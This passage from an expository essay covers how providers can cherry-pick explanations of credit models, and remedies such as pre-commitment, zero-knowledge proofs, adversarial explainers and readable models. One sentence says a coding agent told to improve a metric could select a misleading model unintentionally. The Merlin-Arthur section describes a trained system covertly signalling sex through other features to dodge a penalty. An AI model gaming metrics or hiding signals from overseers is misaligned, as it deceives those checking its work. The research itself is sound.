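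The ratio always stays above 1, so a clean explanation is always some evidence, but after ten tries it is very weak evidence. Even if the results for different applicants were independent, an examiner would need 39 clean explanations of this kind to learn as much as from one the bank had fixed in advance.

### When the number of tries is hidden

A recipient rarely knows how many tries the bank made. Suppose half of the sound banks and half of the unsound ones fix their choices in advance, and the rest try ten times. Then 95% of sound banks and 64% of unsound ones send a clean explanation, so receiving one raises the recipient's confidence that the bank is sound from 50% to 60%. This is lower than 63%, the midpoint between 75% for banks that fix their choices and 51% for banks that try ten times, because the banks that try ten times send more of the clean explanations.

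A clean explanation is worth even less if only the unsound banks search. They then send clean explanations 97% of the time and sound banks only 90% of the time, so a clean explanation slightly lowers the recipient's confidence, to 48%, while an unfavourable one would raise it to 78%. This pattern could not last once recipients understood it, because unsound banks would then do better to search for unfavourable explanations.

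In *Strategic Costly Sample Selection*, a work in progress, Lauermann and Wolinsky (2025) model a sender who pays for each try and shows only the best result to a receiver, who does not see how many tries it took. If the sender does not know whether its case is good, there is always an equilibrium in which the best result is partly informative. If the sender does know, they prove this only under extra conditions, because a sender with a bad case has a reason to try more often. Selection can then make the result more or less informative. It tends to make the result less informative if top results are only slightly more common in good cases, since a sender with a bad case can then imitate a good one by making more tries.

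On average, senders gain nothing from searching for a favorable explanation if the receiver understands what they are doing. With five tries in the example above, 92% of banks raise the receiver's confidence to 55% and the rest reduce it almost to zero, so the average stays at the original 50%. In Lauermann and Wolinsky's model, senders still spend a significant amount on searching even if each try is cheap, but they would spend little if the receiver could see the number of tries.

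### Tries that succeed or fail together

The formula treats every try as independent, but a bank's tries often share a model, a dataset or a method. LIME and SHAP ranked the parts of photographs very similarly in the disagreement study, so a provider who had tried one would have gained little by trying the other. Each additional try therefore weakens the evidence less when the tries are correlated than when they are independent.

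They may also stop weakening it altogether. Suppose 60% of unsound banks can never get a clean explanation, whatever they try, and the other 40% get one in 75% of tries. A single try still succeeds for 30% of unsound banks (0.4 × 0.75). But even with unlimited tries, only 40% of them ever succeed. If all sound banks eventually do, the likelihood ratio is

1 / 0.4 = 2.5

The recipient's confidence after a clean explanation is then 71%, compared with 75% for a single try. If the tries had been independent, it would have fallen to 50%. With enough searching, the number of tries no longer matters, and the strength of the evidence depends only on how many unsound banks have at least one defensible choice that produces a clean explanation.

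The X-hacking experiments give some idea of that number. In about a third of the 23 datasets, an hour of ordinary search for accuracy found no model that beat the baseline and also moved the leading feature out of the top three. Sharma and colleagues also spent up to 12 hours per feature searching for a defensible model that made the feature look unimportant, and found none for 20 of the 92 features they tried. For some of these features, the search may have failed only because the baseline was hard to beat.

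Resistance also depends on how long the provider is willing to search. The targeted search needed 55 minutes to move the leading feature of the German credit data out of the top three, so a bank that gave up after half an hour would have thought it impossible. Within an hour, the search succeeded on 15 of 23 datasets. If unsound banks succeeded at that rate, a clean explanation would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, roughly the same as after three independent tries.

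### Unfavourable explanations

Selection makes a favourable explanation weaker evidence that a model is sound, but it makes an unfavourable one stronger evidence that the model is unsound. After five independent tries, 17% of banks with unsound models still have no favourable explanation to send, compared with one in 100,000 banks with sound models. If an examiner knows that a bank made five tries and still sent an unfavourable explanation, she can be almost certain that its model is unsound.

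An applicant whose bank tells her that her address was decisive has good reason to believe it, even if she doesn't know how many times the bank tried. When half of all banks fix their choices and half try ten times, an unfavourable explanation like this one lowers her confidence from 50% to 12%. If she knew that the bank had tried only once, it would fall to 12.5%. Hidden tries therefore make a clean explanation much less valuable as evidence but hardly affect an unfavourable one.

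This works only if the recipient knows what the bank would rather not say, and she may be wrong about its motive. A bank that can't find an innocent-looking explanation may also send a vague one, and the recipient has to judge whether a bank with nothing to hide would have been equally vague.

Selection can help some examiners because failures become more revealing. Suppose an examiner refuses a model only if her confidence in it falls below 10%. If banks try once, she approves every model, because even an unfavourable explanation leaves her 12.5% confident. If they try twice, two unfavourable explanations lower her confidence to 2%, and she refuses the 49% of unsound models and 1% of sound ones that fail both times. An examiner who needs 70% confidence to approve a model is worse off. A clean explanation is enough for her if banks try once, but if they try twice, it raises her confidence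 only to 66%, so she approves no models.

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, found a similar pattern in a model of medical trials. A researcher treats one patient in each of two cities and reports only the better outcome. In each city, the treatment has a 50% chance of working, and the patient has a 50% chance of doing well without it. An outcome scores one point if the treatment works and another if the patient would have done well anyway. The table gives the evaluator's best estimate of the share of cities where the treatment works.

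| Reported outcome | From one city, chosen at random | The better of two cities |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

Selection hurts an evaluator who approves treatments only if the estimate is above 0.72, because no outcome can raise the estimate that high any more. It helps one who approves anything above 0.2, because a score of 0 now means that the treatment works in neither city. Between these thresholds, selection can help or hurt. At 0.5, the evaluator does better with the selected outcome, because it comes from two experiments.

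These results hold only if the evaluator reasons correctly about what the researcher left out. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested this kind of model in the laboratory and found that the researchers behaved as predicted but the evaluators did not. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate, although in theory this ability sometimes hurts them.

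### When selected results are better than random ones

When an explanation can only be clean or not clean, extra tries soon make sound and unsound banks look alike, because a sound bank can't show anything better than a clean explanation. Explanations that report a number can behave differently. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a large sample with the same number of random results, and shows that either set can be more informative, depending on the distribution of the data.

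Suppose an examiner wants to know how much a bank's model relies on postcodes. The bank takes $k$ measurements, each on a random sample of applicants and each equal to the true value plus a random error. It sends her the one with the largest error in its favour. If she knows $k$, she can correct for the average size of that error, but not for its random variation around the average. The table gives the standard deviation of that variation, scaled to 1 for a single measurement.

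| Measurements taken | Normal errors | Gumbel errors | Exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

Normal errors follow the familiar bell curve, where very large errors are so rare that the largest of many is fairly predictable. Exponential errors have a longer tail, so the largest could be a fluke of almost any size. The Gumbel distribution, which engineers use for extremes such as a river's highest flood each year, is exactly in between. If $F(\varepsilon)$ is the probability that an error is at most $\varepsilon$, the largest of $k$ errors has the distribution $F(\varepsilon)^k$. For Gumbel errors this is

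$$F(\varepsilon)^k=\exp\left(-k\,e^{-\varepsilon}\right)=F(\varepsilon-\log k)$$

Selection thus only adds $\log k$ to the error, and the examiner can subtract that amount. For a single reported result, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that more selection helps her if the logarithm of $-\log F$ curves downwards, as with normal errors, and hurts her if it curves upwards, as with exponential errors.

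The comparison is between one selected result and one random result. The bank could always serve her better by sending every result. The average of ten normal measurements has a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the most favourable one.

She also has to know how many measurements the bank took. The most favourable of ten normally distributed measurements is too favourable by 1.54 standard deviations on average, and the most favourable of 100 by 2.51. If she assumes ten when the bank took 100, her estimate will still be too favourable by almost one standard deviation on average. A 2018 draft of *Strategic Sample Selection* concludes that uncertainty about the number of tries tends to hurt the evaluator, although a selected result can still be better than a random one.

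The draft also shows that selection can help an evaluator who doesn't suspect it, if she strongly favours rejection to begin with. Suppose 1,000 of 21,000 models are sound. Sound models score 2 on average on a test and unsound ones score 0, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. To make as few mistakes as possible, the evaluator approves models that score above about 2.5.

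Banks submit one score: 691 sound models refused + 125 unsound models approved = 816 mistakes

Banks submit the better of two: 477 refused + 249 approved = 726 mistakes

Her standard was so strict that she rejected most sound models. The inflated scores correct more mistakes than they introduce.

This theory is better suited to cases where a bank repeats one calculation on different random samples, because the results vary around a true value and averages of large samples have roughly normal errors. If the bank instead switches from SHAP to LIME or changes the comparison group, there is no true attribution to compare the results with, in Bordt and colleagues' view. The examiner could still treat the results as noisy evidence about something that does have a true value, such as whether the model discriminates, but she would need to know how such results vary for sound and unsound models.

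The bottom row of the table, where the bank has unlimited tries, allows a different approach. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the examiner then learns the true value if the errors are normal or cannot exceed some maximum. Suppose a measurement can understate a model's reliance on postcodes by at most five points. A bank that searches long enough will report a figure almost exactly five points too low, so the examiner can add five. She does not need the bank to search if she can work out for herself the most and least favourable results that a defensible choice could produce. If a statement holds at both extremes, the bank could not have produced it by selection.

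### Statements on which every good model agrees

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, developed this approach for the choice of model. They fix the attribution method and report only those statements that are true of every model in the Rashomon set. Suppose a bank could defend any of three models, which give these attributions for one refused applicant:

| Model | Debts | Income | Postcode | Age |
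|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.2 |

The method first drops age, because it counted for the applicant in some models and against the applicant in others. It then compares the remaining features in pairs. All three models rank debts above income and above the postcode, so the method reports both rankings. The order of income and the postcode differs between models, so the method leaves that pair unranked. A bank that chose model C could have reported the postcode as a distant third, but it can't get that result from this method.

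A ranking that leaves some pairs undecided is called a partial order. For features whose attributions have the same sign in every good model, feature $i$ ranks no higher than feature $j$ if

$$|\phi_i(h)|\le|\phi_j(h)|\quad\text{for every model } h \text{ in the Rashomon set}$$

One good model that contradicts a statement is enough to remove it, even if 999 others support it. Laberge and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that the contradicting model is also good. In their opening example, four of five neural networks ranked one feature above another, although the two were equally important by design. The fifth, which ranked them the other way round, was the second most accurate. Requiring unanimity also keeps the ranking consistent, whereas under a majority rule the models could rank A above B, B above C, and C above A.

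A Rashomon set can contain infinitely many models, so the researchers calculate the extremes directly. In an additive model, each feature makes a separate contribution to the output. For the additive models they study, with squared error as the measure of performance, the attributions of feature $j$ across the set have the range

$$\hat\phi_j \pm w_j\sqrt{\epsilon-\hat L}$$

where $\hat\phi_j$ is the attribution in the most accurate model, $\hat L$ is that model's error, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error allowed. The width $w_j$ depends on the data, and is large if other features carry nearly the same information. For random forests, the researchers train 1,000 trees and consider every forest that contains at least a certain number of them. If that number is 798, the lowest possible attribution is the average of the 798 lowest attributions among the trees.

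They first applied this to house prices, counting a model as good if its error was within $200 of the best model's. For one of the most expensive houses, the quality of materials and finish added the most to the predicted price in every good model. Three other features also mattered, but their ranking varied between models. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the most accurate model but not in every good model, so the method left the garage out.

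They then used it on reoffending scores from COMPAS, which Fisher and colleagues had also studied. A 22-year-old Black man with no earlier offences scored 6, and a 54-year-old white man with three earlier offences scored 3. In the model that best reproduced such scores, both age and race helped to explain the difference. Age mattered most in all the models within 2% of that model's error. The effect of race varied between them, and in some of them the younger man's race lowered his score.

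This does not show that COMPAS ignores race. The researchers' models had seven features, while COMPAS has 137, and the models imitated its scores without the researchers having access to the tool. Even with access, disagreement among good models would show only that a good model need not use race, and COMPAS still might. Agreement among good models does support a conclusion about a particular model. If every good model in a class ranks debts first, the bank's model does too, as long as it is one of them.

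The third dataset was census records, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The researchers allowed models an error rate of up to 17%, about three percentage points above the best. Of the statements that a single model would have supported, 54% held across all the models within that limit. One woman earned more than $50,000, although the forests gave this a probability of only 4 to 20%. None of the forests gave her gender much importance. Laberge and colleagues suggest that if she sued a company, it could use this agreement among the forests in court. It would be better evidence than the attributions of one model that the company had picked.

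But it would not be conclusive. The forests differ only in which of the same 1,000 trees they contain, so a company that could choose another kind of model would have more freedom than the test covers. The census records also have a feature for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". A forest could use it to treat men and women differently while the attribution for gender stayed near zero.

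### Who chooses the models and the tolerance

Laberge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the right tolerance. They plot how many statements survive at each level and look for a point after which a small increase makes little difference. A bank could use that freedom to avoid a statement about postcodes, by setting the tolerance wide enough that some barely acceptable model disagrees with the statement. It could also set a narrow tolerance to support a statement it wanted to make.

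Changing the tolerance can remove or restore statements but can't reverse them, because a wider tolerance only adds models to the set. An examiner could therefore ask how far the tolerance can rise before each statement fails. Suppose the most accurate additive model gives debts an attribution of 3, and a tolerance of 1 above that model's error allows a range of 2 to 4. The range widens with the square root of the tolerance, so it doesn't reach zero until the tolerance is 9. A statement about debts that holds until then is much safer than one that fails at 1.1.

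Model class reliance, Fisher and colleagues' range for how much good models rely on a feature, has the same problem. Their partial answer, which Laberge and colleagues consider the most promising, links the tolerance to the probability that the range includes the true reliance of the best model in the class. With an extension of this result, an examiner could choose a tolerance that makes a false statement about that model unlikely.

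Consensus depends on the model class as well as the tolerance, so a statement on which all linear models agree may fail once decision trees are allowed. Laberge and colleagues can calculate consensus only for additive models, random forests and one other family, and they suspect that the Rashomon sets of neural networks are too large to estimate. Woźnica and colleagues describe variable importance clouds, which Dong and Rudin proposed in 2020 to show the range of feature importance across a Rashomon set. They also describe CASHomon sets, a 2026 proposal by Ewald and colleagues that covers several model classes and their settings at once.

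The benchmark by Woźnica and colleagues shows how much these definitions matter. As the tolerance rose from 1% to 15%, the share of neural networks among H2O's good models rose from 12% to 30%. The choice of performance measure also matters, since AutoGluon's best model was more accurate on 24 of the 28 datasets, but H2O's found a larger share of the positive cases on 25. An examiner who counted a model as good on either measure would have to include models that one of the measures excludes, and fewer statements would then hold for all the good models.

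Redundant features are a harder problem, because they can leave no consensus even at the narrowest tolerance. With the two flags that always coincide, equally accurate models can rely entirely on income or entirely on the postcode, so the method would give no result for either. Laberge and colleagues expected this with the house prices, so they kept only one of any two strongly correlated features. A bank that did the same could keep income and drop the postcode.

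The examiner can partly get around this by asking about the two features together. The marginal SHAP attributions for income and postcode add up to 2.8 whichever formula the bank picks, so she can tell that together they raised the applicant's score by 2.8, though not how much each contributed.

The same test can be applied to the choice of method. The first bank's score had five sets of attributions, from LIME and from SHAP with different versions and comparison groups. The attribution to income ranged from 1.2 to 2 and the attribution to the postcode from 0 to 3, and neither always ranked first. Income counted against the applicant in all five sets, but the postcode did so in only some, so an applicant who suspects discrimination would still have to check the model itself.

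## Taking the choice away from the provider

An explanation is better evidence if the bank had fewer explanations to choose from. A regulator could therefore make the bank commit to its choices in advance and prove that it kept to them. The regulator could also give the other side its own explainer, or require a model that people can read.

### Committing in advance

Because examiners can rarely detect selection afterwards, Hinns and colleagues want rules that limit the choices beforehand. A provider would have to state its whole explanation specification, including the random seeds, the rule for ties and how long the search for counterfactuals runs. It should give that length in steps rather than minutes, since a faster computer completes more steps in the same time and may find a different explanation. If a method involves chance, a policy should set the seeds in advance or require results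 that combine several seeds.

The value of a commitment depends on what the bank has seen before making it. Suppose three defensible methods list the postcode among the main features for 20%, 30% and 40% of refused applicants, independently of each other.

Method chosen for each letter: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 2.4% of letters must mention the postcode

One method for every letter: at least 20%

A bank that chooses its explanation method after seeing an applicant's results can keep the postcode out of nearly every letter. If it has to commit to a method before any complaint arrives, it can't tailor the method to the complainant, but it can still test all three on past applicants and pick the one whose explanations mention postcodes least. Hinns and colleagues would like regulators to agree on a common specification for each field, such as banking, which would stop the bank from making that choice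 too.

Committing to a way of choosing the model is harder. Sharma and colleagues think registered plans could help if they cover all the models and settings that an automated search might try. The plan must also lead to a single model. The bank with two flags that always coincide can't just commit to keeping the most accurate formula, because all its formulas are equally accurate. The plan also needs a rule for ties, which determines whether the formula uses income or the postcode. If the rule is to keep the first formula found, the plan must also fix the order of the search.

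Chou and colleagues think registration takes little effort for one-off analyses, such as DNA evidence in a trial, and point to drug trials as a precedent. It suits a lender less well, because the lender keeps updating its model and may even change its objectives. They suggest keeping dated versions and using public, general-purpose models that leave little to adjust. In their experiments, one such model had between 16 and 144 configurations to try, depending on the dataset, compared with the 450 they tried for each of the other five model types. They also warn that a coding agent told to improve some metric could select a model in this way without anyone intending it. Checking the final model against a registered plan would help there too.

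These are recommendations, and none of the three studies tested whether commitment makes explanations more reliable.

### Proving that the bank kept to its method

A bank could also break its promise, and an applicant who can't see the model couldn't tell. *ExpProof* addresses this problem for LIME. The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model, a short string that reveals nothing about the model's weights but that the bank can't later match to different weights. With each decision, the bank sends an explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the bank calculated the explanation correctly from the committed model, and reveals nothing else about the model.

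The bank can therefore no longer use one model for decisions and another for explanations, or replace the model after an audit. It also can't rerun LIME until it gets a convenient sample. LIME makes randomly altered copies of the applicant's data, and in this scheme two numbers determine the copies. The bank commits to one number before it hears from the applicant, and the applicant sends the other.

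Proving each step of LIME would be slow, so the system checks the answer instead of repeating the whole calculation. LIME looks for the weights $w$ that minimise an error $l(w)$. A related function $g$, called the dual, never exceeds the lowest possible error. If the bank supplies values $u$ and $v$ for which

$$l(w)-g(u,v)\le\epsilon$$

then its weights are within $\epsilon$ of the best possible error, and nobody has to search for the best weights to confirm this.

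The researchers tested the system on census data and two credit datasets, using a server with 64 processors.

| | LIME | LIME started at the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.2 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10 kilobytes | 18 kilobytes |

At the first speed, proofs for 1,000 letters would take about 20 hours. The second version is for applicants far from the threshold. Ordinary LIME may give no feature any importance for them, because the model refuses all the nearby copies. The second version looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains that case. The models were very small, with two layers of 16 units in the neural networks and five or six trees in the forests.

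A proof shows that the bank followed its method, but not why it chose that method or model. The bank with the coinciding flags could pick the formula that ignores postcodes, commit to it, and prove to every applicant that LIME gives the postcode zero weight. It could also commit to a bandwidth that makes income look irrelevant, and the system lets it keep that bandwidth secret.

*ExpProof* suggests adding a proof of training to rule out models that a provider has trained to produce harmless-looking explanations. Chou and colleagues note that such a proof certifies only that a training run could have produced the model, so a model the provider selected for its harmless-looking explanations would still pass. A provider can also influence the result by engineering the training data.

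### Giving the other side an explainer

Courts let the opposing party reply rather than relying on limits to what each party may argue. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when this brings out the truth, assuming that the parties can withhold information but not falsify it. A decision maker who is well informed and sceptical may not need competing parties, because she can draw the right conclusion from one party's silence. If she isn't, competition does not guarantee that the truth comes out, but it helps if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. In the clearest case, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known, so all of it comes out.

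In the toy example, the bank would tell an examiner that a higher income would have reversed the refusal, and the applicant's lawyer would add that a different address would have too. The examiner would learn both facts even if she never thought to ask about the address. But the lawyer would have to be able to run the model to make this point.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) shows why each side's access matters. Two companies each sell a drug with a 20% chance of working well for any given customer. Half of the customers always buy the drug that is more likely to work for them, and the other half buy it only if that chance is above 50%. Each company decides whether to let customers find out if its drug works for them. The table gives the share of customers who buy each company's drug.

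| | Company B stays silent | Company B reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company A stays silent | A 25%, B 25% | A 40%, B 20% |
| Company A reveals | A 20%, B 40% | A 34%, B 34% |

Both drug companies would sell more if both revealed the facts about their drugs, but each does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Customers therefore learn nothing, although they would learn everything if the companies colluded. If each company could reveal facts about the other's drug as well as its own, full disclosure would be an equilibrium.

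Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition never leads to less information than collusion, whatever the parties want, if each party can reveal on its own anything that they could all reveal together. Without that condition, competition leads to less information for some preferences. An applicant's expert would therefore need as much access to the model as the bank has. The theory also assumes that producing information costs nothing and that the parties know no more than the decision maker when they choose what to investigate. The second assumption is false for a bank that has already tested its model. Competition does have some laboratory support. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders revealed more in total than a single one.

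Competition helps less if the two sides argue about attributions, because both can choose which ones to show. In the earlier invented example, an explanation is clean if the postcode is not among the main features, and a single try gives a clean explanation for 90% of sound models and 30% of unsound ones. Suppose the bank and the applicant's expert both search the same ten independent tries. The bank shows a clean explanation if there is one, and the expert shows one that isn't clean if there is one.

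| The examiner sees | Sound models | Unsound models | Confidence that the model is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a clean explanation | 35% | almost 0 | almost 100% |
| One of each | 65% | 97% | 40% |
| Only an unfavourable explanation | almost 0 | 3% | almost 0 |

When only the bank explained the model, a clean explanation left her 51% confident. Now the expert finds nothing wrong with about a third of sound models, which clears them. In most cases, though, she gets two conflicting explanations, both correct, and knows little more than before. But a question about what the model would do has a definite answer that either side can demonstrate. For example, she could ask whether it would have approved the same application from another address.

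### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The model can also include an opponent. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) trains three programs together. Merlin receives a whole case and passes a few of its features to Arthur, which has to classify the case from those features alone. Morgana also passes on features of the case, but is trained to make Arthur give the wrong answer. Arthur isn't told which of them chose the features and may answer "don't know". The features Merlin chooses serve as the explanation.

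Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose the sea appears as often in pictures of boats as in pictures of islands, and so does the sky. Merlin could show Arthur the sea from every picture of a boat and the sky from every picture of an island. Arthur would always be right, although neither feature is evidence of the picture's subject. Morgana can break the code by showing the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur then learns to answer "don't know" to both features, and Merlin has to show something that distinguishes boats from islands.

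The guarantee concerns precision. Take a random case and the features Merlin chose from it, then look at all the cases that share those features. Precision is the share of them that belong to the same class as the original case, averaged over cases. With two equally common classes, uninformative features have a precision of 50%. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision}\ \ge\ 1-\epsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s}{1-\epsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\epsilon_s/B}$$

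Here $\epsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to give the right answer with Merlin's features, and $\epsilon_s$ is how often Morgana tricks him into the wrong one, each for the class where it is higher. An examiner can measure both on test cases. $B$ is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The other two quantities are harder to establish. $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding persuasive features with Merlin's, and $\kappa$ measures an awkward kind of correlation in the data. If both error rates are 5% and the classes are equally common, the guarantee is:

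| κ/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 6 | 71% |
| 12 | 56% |

An example with 14 pictures illustrates $\kappa$. The first class has six pictures, each of a different fish, and one picture of six fruits. The second class has six pictures, each of a different one of those fruits, and one picture of all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second. This works for 12 of the 14 pictures, and Morgana can exploit it only in the two that contain six objects. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish does not help identify the class. Here $\kappa$ is 6. Nobody can currently confirm that a real dataset has a low value, but the researchers conjecture that Merlin would struggle to find such patterns even where they exist.

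For tabular data, Morgana can sometimes try every option. Census records with 14 features, for example, have only 3,432 different sets of seven features. For larger problems, the researchers argue that $\alpha$ should be high if Morgana's search is at least as powerful as Merlin's. An auditor could therefore test a firm's hiring model with her own Morgana, if she can match the firm's computing power.

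The researchers also tried to make the system hide discrimination. Using census records, they trained it to accept only men, let Merlin send only one feature, and penalised Merlin for sending a person's sex. When they ignored Morgana, Merlin signalled sex by sending education for men and working hours for women. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin revealed sex despite the penalty. A larger penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the system no longer discriminated.

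That result depended on leaving out marital status and family relationship. When the records included them, Merlin could use them to tell Arthur a person's sex. A bank's system could similarly pass on a feature that stands in for the postcode. The method thus stops a provider from presenting uninformative features as reasons, but someone must still judge which informative features are acceptable. It also requires a new kind of classifier, which may be less accurate than an ordinary one, and can't explain a model that a bank already uses. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same approach to concepts instead of raw inputs.

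### Reconciling rival models

If the bank and an examiner each have a good model and the two disagree about an applicant, they could use past outcomes to settle the disagreement. Reconcile, a correction method that Chou and colleagues tested, does this for one group at a time. Suppose that in one group the first model predicts a 60% chance of repayment on average and the second predicts 40%, and that 55% repaid. Reconcile raises the second model's predictions for the group by 15 points, because correcting that model improves accuracy more. It repeats this process until the two models' predictions differ by more than five points for no more than 2% of people, or until no correction helps.

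The test used the four datasets from their study of reversed decisions. Each time, one party had the reference model and the other had selected a good model that reversed the reference model's decision for a particular person. The percentages appear to cover only people whose decision some good model could reverse.

| What the model predicts | Both adopt the reference decision | Both adopt the selected model's decision | Still disagree |
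|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity credit | 75% | 7% | 19% |
| Rearrest of defendants | 54% | 31% | 15% |
| Income above $50,000 | 20% | 9% | 71% |
| Credit risk in Germany | 50% | 42% | 8% |

Reconcile settled most disagreements on three of the four datasets, and the reference model prevailed more often than the selected one on all four. Even so, the reversed decision survived two to seven times as often with the selected model as with a good model picked at random. That comparison includes random models that agreed with the reference model from the start, because Chou and colleagues count finding a model that disagrees as part of the selecting party's gain.

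Reconcile also requires data on people's outcomes, and a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It does not help when a provider selects a model only for its explanation. In the example of the two coinciding flags, both formulas give every real applicant the same score, so there is no disagreement for Reconcile to settle.

### Models that people can read

A regulator could also do without post-hoc explanations and require a model simple enough to read. Hinns and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Rudin that urges developers to use such models for high-stakes decisions, because complex models are opaque and easy to manipulate. If the toy bank published its rule, anyone could see that it refuses people who have both flags. The bank could still send a letter that mentions only income, but the applicant could compare the letter with the rule. The bank's choice of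 explanation method, settings and reference data would no longer matter.

The objection is that there are also many simple models to choose from. Sharma and colleagues cite studies of equally good alternatives among linear models, additive models and small decision trees. Breiman's example of 140,000 ways to choose five variables used linear models, which are among the easiest to read. A bank can search readable models for one that doesn't mention postcodes, just as it can search complex ones.

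With a complex model, the bank can rely on postcodes and choose an explanation that leaves them out. With a published formula, it can leave postcodes out of the explanation only by taking them out of the formula, which can change its decisions. For example, if a postcode flag and an income flag differ for 3 applicants in 100, replacing a rule based on postcode with one based on income changes the decisions for those three.

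But a bank can take the postcode out of its formula and still refuse the same people, as the coinciding flags showed. An examiner would therefore need to compare approval rates between postcodes, as she would with a complex model.

Readable models may also predict less well. In the American credit study, the linear formula that came close to the complex model's accuracy used all 518 variables, which would be hard for anyone to understand. The bank also has to publish the formula, which it may resist by arguing that applicants would game it or that it is a trade secret. If the bank sends applicants only a letter, they can't check the explanation any better than they could with a complex model.
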